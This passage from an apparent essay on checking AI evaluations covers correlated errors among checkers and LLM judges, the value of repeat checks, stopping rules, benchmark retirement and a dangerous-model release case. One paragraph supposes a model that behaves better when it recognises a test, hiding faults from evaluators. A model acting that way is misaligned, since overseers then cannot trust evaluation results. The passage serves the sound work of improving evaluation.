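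A different kind of check can find more of the remaining faults than repeating the same check, even if it is less thorough. After one check, 4.4% of evaluations are still faulty, and repeating the check finds only 38% of those faults. A different check that finds half of them leaves 2.2% of evaluations faulty, as would running the first check two more times.

### Whether checkers miss the same faults

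Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out the general case. Let θ be the probability that a check misses a particular fault, and let E stand for the average over all faults. One check misses a share E(θ) of the faults, and two checks of the same kind miss

E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ).

Assuming independence is too optimistic unless all faults are equally hard to find, because the variance is zero only in that case. In the example above, θ is 1 for a fifth of the faults and 0.3 for the rest, so E(θ) is 0.44. If the checks were independent, 19% of the faults (0.44²) would survive two checks, but 27% do.

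Two different kinds of check, A and B, will both miss a share E(θ_A)E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) of faults, where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that A and B miss a given fault. If the faults that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer faults than independent checks would.

Littlewood and colleagues used an experiment to illustrate how two different checks can find more faults than the same check done twice. Computer science students looked for 16 planted faults in two railway-signalling programs. One fault was missed by 81% of the students who read the code but only 28% of those who ran tests. Another was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readings would leave 24.4% of the faults undetected, two rounds of testing 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. Nobody carried out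 the second checks, and 16 faults is a small sample. Mixing methods isn't always best, since using a much better method twice can find more faults than using each method once.

Hiring separate people doesn't guarantee a different kind of check. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program and ran them all on a million test cases. Every version was right more than 99% of the time. Two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities.

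Language models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. When models share errors, taking a majority vote may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

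Models also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier research that typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found similar overlap when models estimated quantities, and did not detect more overlap within model families than between them. A second judge from another family may therefore be a weaker check than one would hope.

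These studies measured how models answer questions, which is a different task from finding faults in an evaluation. But Kim and colleagues found that shared errors also led LLM judges to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In the programming case, a developer that already uses one LLM judge will probably learn more by running the repaired code on new inputs than by adding a second judge. Similarly, Scriven thinks it is always desirable for a meta-evaluator to use a different checklist from the evaluator's, although the same one can still work very well.

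### What another check is worth

A simple rule is to run another check as long as the chance that it changes the decision, multiplied by the loss that change would avoid, outweighs the time and money the check takes.

When a fifth of the faults are invisible to this kind of check, the second check finds a fault in 1.7% of evaluations. If acting on a wrong conclusion costs $1 million, and the company would change its decision on learning of the fault, the second check is worth about $17,000. The first is worth $56,000 and a third only $5,000. At $10,000 per check, the company should pay for two and then stop, unless it can find a different kind of check. One that found half the faults left after the second check would be worth about $13,600.

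Scriven's figures pass this test for an ordinary programme. If a wrong conclusion wastes the whole $100,000, the first check is worth $5,600 and the second about $1,700, well above the $1,000 and $100 he would spend. This assumes that those sums buy checks this good. His ratio is a poor guide for bigger decisions, because it bases the checking budget on the cost of the evaluation rather than the cost of being wrong. A $10,000 evaluation that settles a $1 million question warrants more than $1,000 of checking.

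A check that finds a serious fault is still worthless if the result cannot change any decision. Zhang and Esposito (2026) prove in *Reliability of AI Agents* that evaluating an AI agent already in use has no value to a firm that has fixed its schedule of repairs in advance. Likewise, if the company in the programming case will dismiss its human reviewer whatever the audit finds, it may as well not pay for the audit.

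Looking only one check ahead can also lead people to stop too early. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) points out that several tests may be useful together even if none is worth running alone. Suppose the company will keep its reviewer unless auditors have approved both the grader and the items. Auditing only one of them can't change the decision, but auditing both can.

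Sometimes the company can stop without knowing how good the next check would be. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) notes that stopping is certainly right when even perfect information would cost more than it is worth. After two checks, 2.7% of the evaluations are still faulty, and a perfect third check would be worth about $27,000, so the company should stop if the cheapest available check costs $30,000.

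False alarms make a check less valuable. If the third check wrongly finds a fault in 2% of sound evaluations, and each false alarm causes a delay that costs $100,000, the expected cost is about $1,900. This reduces the value of the check from $5,000 to about $3,100.

Deciding when to stop running the model is an easier problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that ends sampling once the interval around a score is narrow enough. In nine trial settings, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs, with equivalent conclusions overall. It stops less readily when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success can matter a great deal. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) includes a rule for stopping once a score is clearly above or below a threshold. Such rules free money for other checks but can't replace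 those checks, because they don't test the items or the answer key.

### What the rule leaves out

Evaluators seldom know the probabilities that the rule requires. Planted faults and earlier audits can give rough estimates, and sometimes a range is enough. The value of a check is proportional to the share of faulty evaluations, so if that share is between 2% and 20%, the second check is worth between $3,400 and $34,000. A company should buy the check if it costs $3,000 and refuse it if it costs $40,000, but if it costs $15,000, the company needs a better estimate of the share.

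Very low failure rates are hard to confirm by testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods can't establish the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. They also argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that, at that level of reliability, separately written versions of a program fail independently.

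When the possible loss is very large, following the rule can lead an evaluator to do the wrong work. Suppose a wrong conclusion would cost $10 billion. Even the tenth check of the same kind would be worth about $11,000, so an evaluator following the rule would run it for $10,000. But the faults this check can't find would still carry an expected loss of $200 million. The rule is only sensible if the evaluator also considers different checks and the option of not going ahead.

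*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act on stored information, adds a limit on the probability of serious harm. If the probability exceeds the limit, the agent may not proceed, even when proceeding has the lowest expected cost. With a limit of 1%, repeating the same kind of check would never permit a release in the example, because the risk never falls below 2%. Somebody still has to choose the limit and estimate the risk, but the limit prevents a large expected benefit from justifying an arbitrarily high risk.

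The rule also assumes that nobody is hiding the faults. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test, or a developer that shows auditors only its best runs, makes more of the faults invisible. If half of them are invisible instead of a fifth, two checks leave 5.5% of evaluations faulty instead of 2.7%. Detection rates from cases where nobody hid faults would then be badly misleading, and repeating a check that the developer already knows about or the model can recognise would achieve little.

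Finally, checking takes time. If a month's delay costs the company $50,000, a month-long check worth $17,000 is a bad investment. The delay may harm customers too, by keeping a useful product from them or leaving a faulty one in use. The evaluation's results may also go out of date before the check is finished.

### Stopping provisionally

An evaluator can stop checking without treating the question as closed by stating what her conclusion assumes, when it expires, and what would make her check again.

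Zhang and Esposito offer a way to set the expiry date. They studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants, using human ratings of 2,611 interviews from March to August 2026. After about five weeks, uncertainty about the agent's current reliability was as large as the biggest change they had observed after any software update. The estimate is imprecise and depends on a few abrupt changes in one agent, so five weeks isn't a general rule. Their formula for the best interval between evaluations is more widely useful:

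h = √(2c / κq),

where c is the cost of a round of evaluation, q is how fast the agent's reliability drifts, and κ is how much the resulting uncertainty costs. Suppose a round costs $8,000, and each week since the last one adds $1,000 to the expected weekly loss from relying on old results. The best interval is then √(16,000/1,000), or four weeks. If a round cost four times as much, the interval would double. The formula assumes gradual drift and little sampling error.

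Renewing an evaluation can introduce errors. In the same study, two reviewers who rated the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and the arrival of the stricter one hid much of the agent's improvement. A new checker and her predecessor should therefore rate some of the same outputs. Complaints can provide another check that takes little effort. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This is consistent with the improvement in the ratings but doesn't prove that evaluation caused the improvement.

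Sudden changes can make an evaluation out of date before it expires, so the evaluator also needs triggers for reopening it. In the programming case, the developer could reopen the evaluation if it changes the model, the scaffold or the grader, or if a reviewer rejects at least 30 of 100 repairs. The second trigger would go off about 1% of the time if the true rate of bad repairs were still 20%, and nearly 90% of the time if the rate had risen to 35%. This trigger depends on a reviewer, so a company that dismisses its reviewer because of the original score should still have somebody read a sample of the repairs.

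For benchmarks, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose seven reasons for retirement:

- Models score so close to the maximum that further gains reveal little.
- Models have memorised the items.
- The mix of answers is unbalanced, so a model can do well by always giving the commonest one.
- Too many labels are wrong.
- The task no longer matters or is effectively solved.
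- An assumption behind the benchmark no longer holds.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose that whoever retires a benchmark should notify its users and publish a report with the reasons, an effective date, any alternatives, and advice on interpreting old scores. The proposal would also let government agencies or industry panels retire a benchmark without its developers' consent, subject to appeal, because companies have little incentive to abandon tests on which their models do well.

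They deliberately set no thresholds, which leaves the hardest decisions open. They cite a review of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, that found errors in 6.49% of all questions but in 57% of the virology questions it examined. That is a good reason to retire the virology questions and correct the rest. The overall error rate might be tolerable for comparing models 20 points apart, but hardly for models two points apart.

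The partly fictional sample report on SWE-bench takes effect in November 2025 and recommends SWE-bench Verified as a replacement. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that replacement three months later, so a recommended replacement needs an expiry date too.

### A product update and a dangerous model

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its repair tool is better than the old one. A wrong choice would cost about $20,000 before complaints exposed it, and the company could restore the old version within a day. With the same error rates as before, the first check is worth $1,120, the second about $340 and the third about $100. If each check costs $500 of a colleague's time, the company should stop after one. It can estimate the error rates from earlier updates, and nobody has much reason to hide a fault.

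If a developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities because its evaluation wrongly concluded that the safeguards work, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company, and the developer can't recall the model's weights once it has published them. The developer has few earlier cases from which to estimate error rates, and the model may behave differently in tests. A new kind of check would be worth $10 million if it had a 0.1% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss, but nobody can measure that chance with much confidence.

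The developer should therefore set a limit on the probability of serious harm before it sees the results, and choose checks that fail in different ways. It could have outsiders try to misuse the model, test the model with its refusals removed, and check whether the grader flags answers known to be dangerous. Releasing the model to a few supervised users first would reduce the possible harm and let the developer withdraw the model if a trigger is met.

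The developer can also stop checking without releasing the model. If the estimated risk is above the limit and no affordable check is likely to lower the estimate enough, the money is better spent on changing the model or its safeguards.
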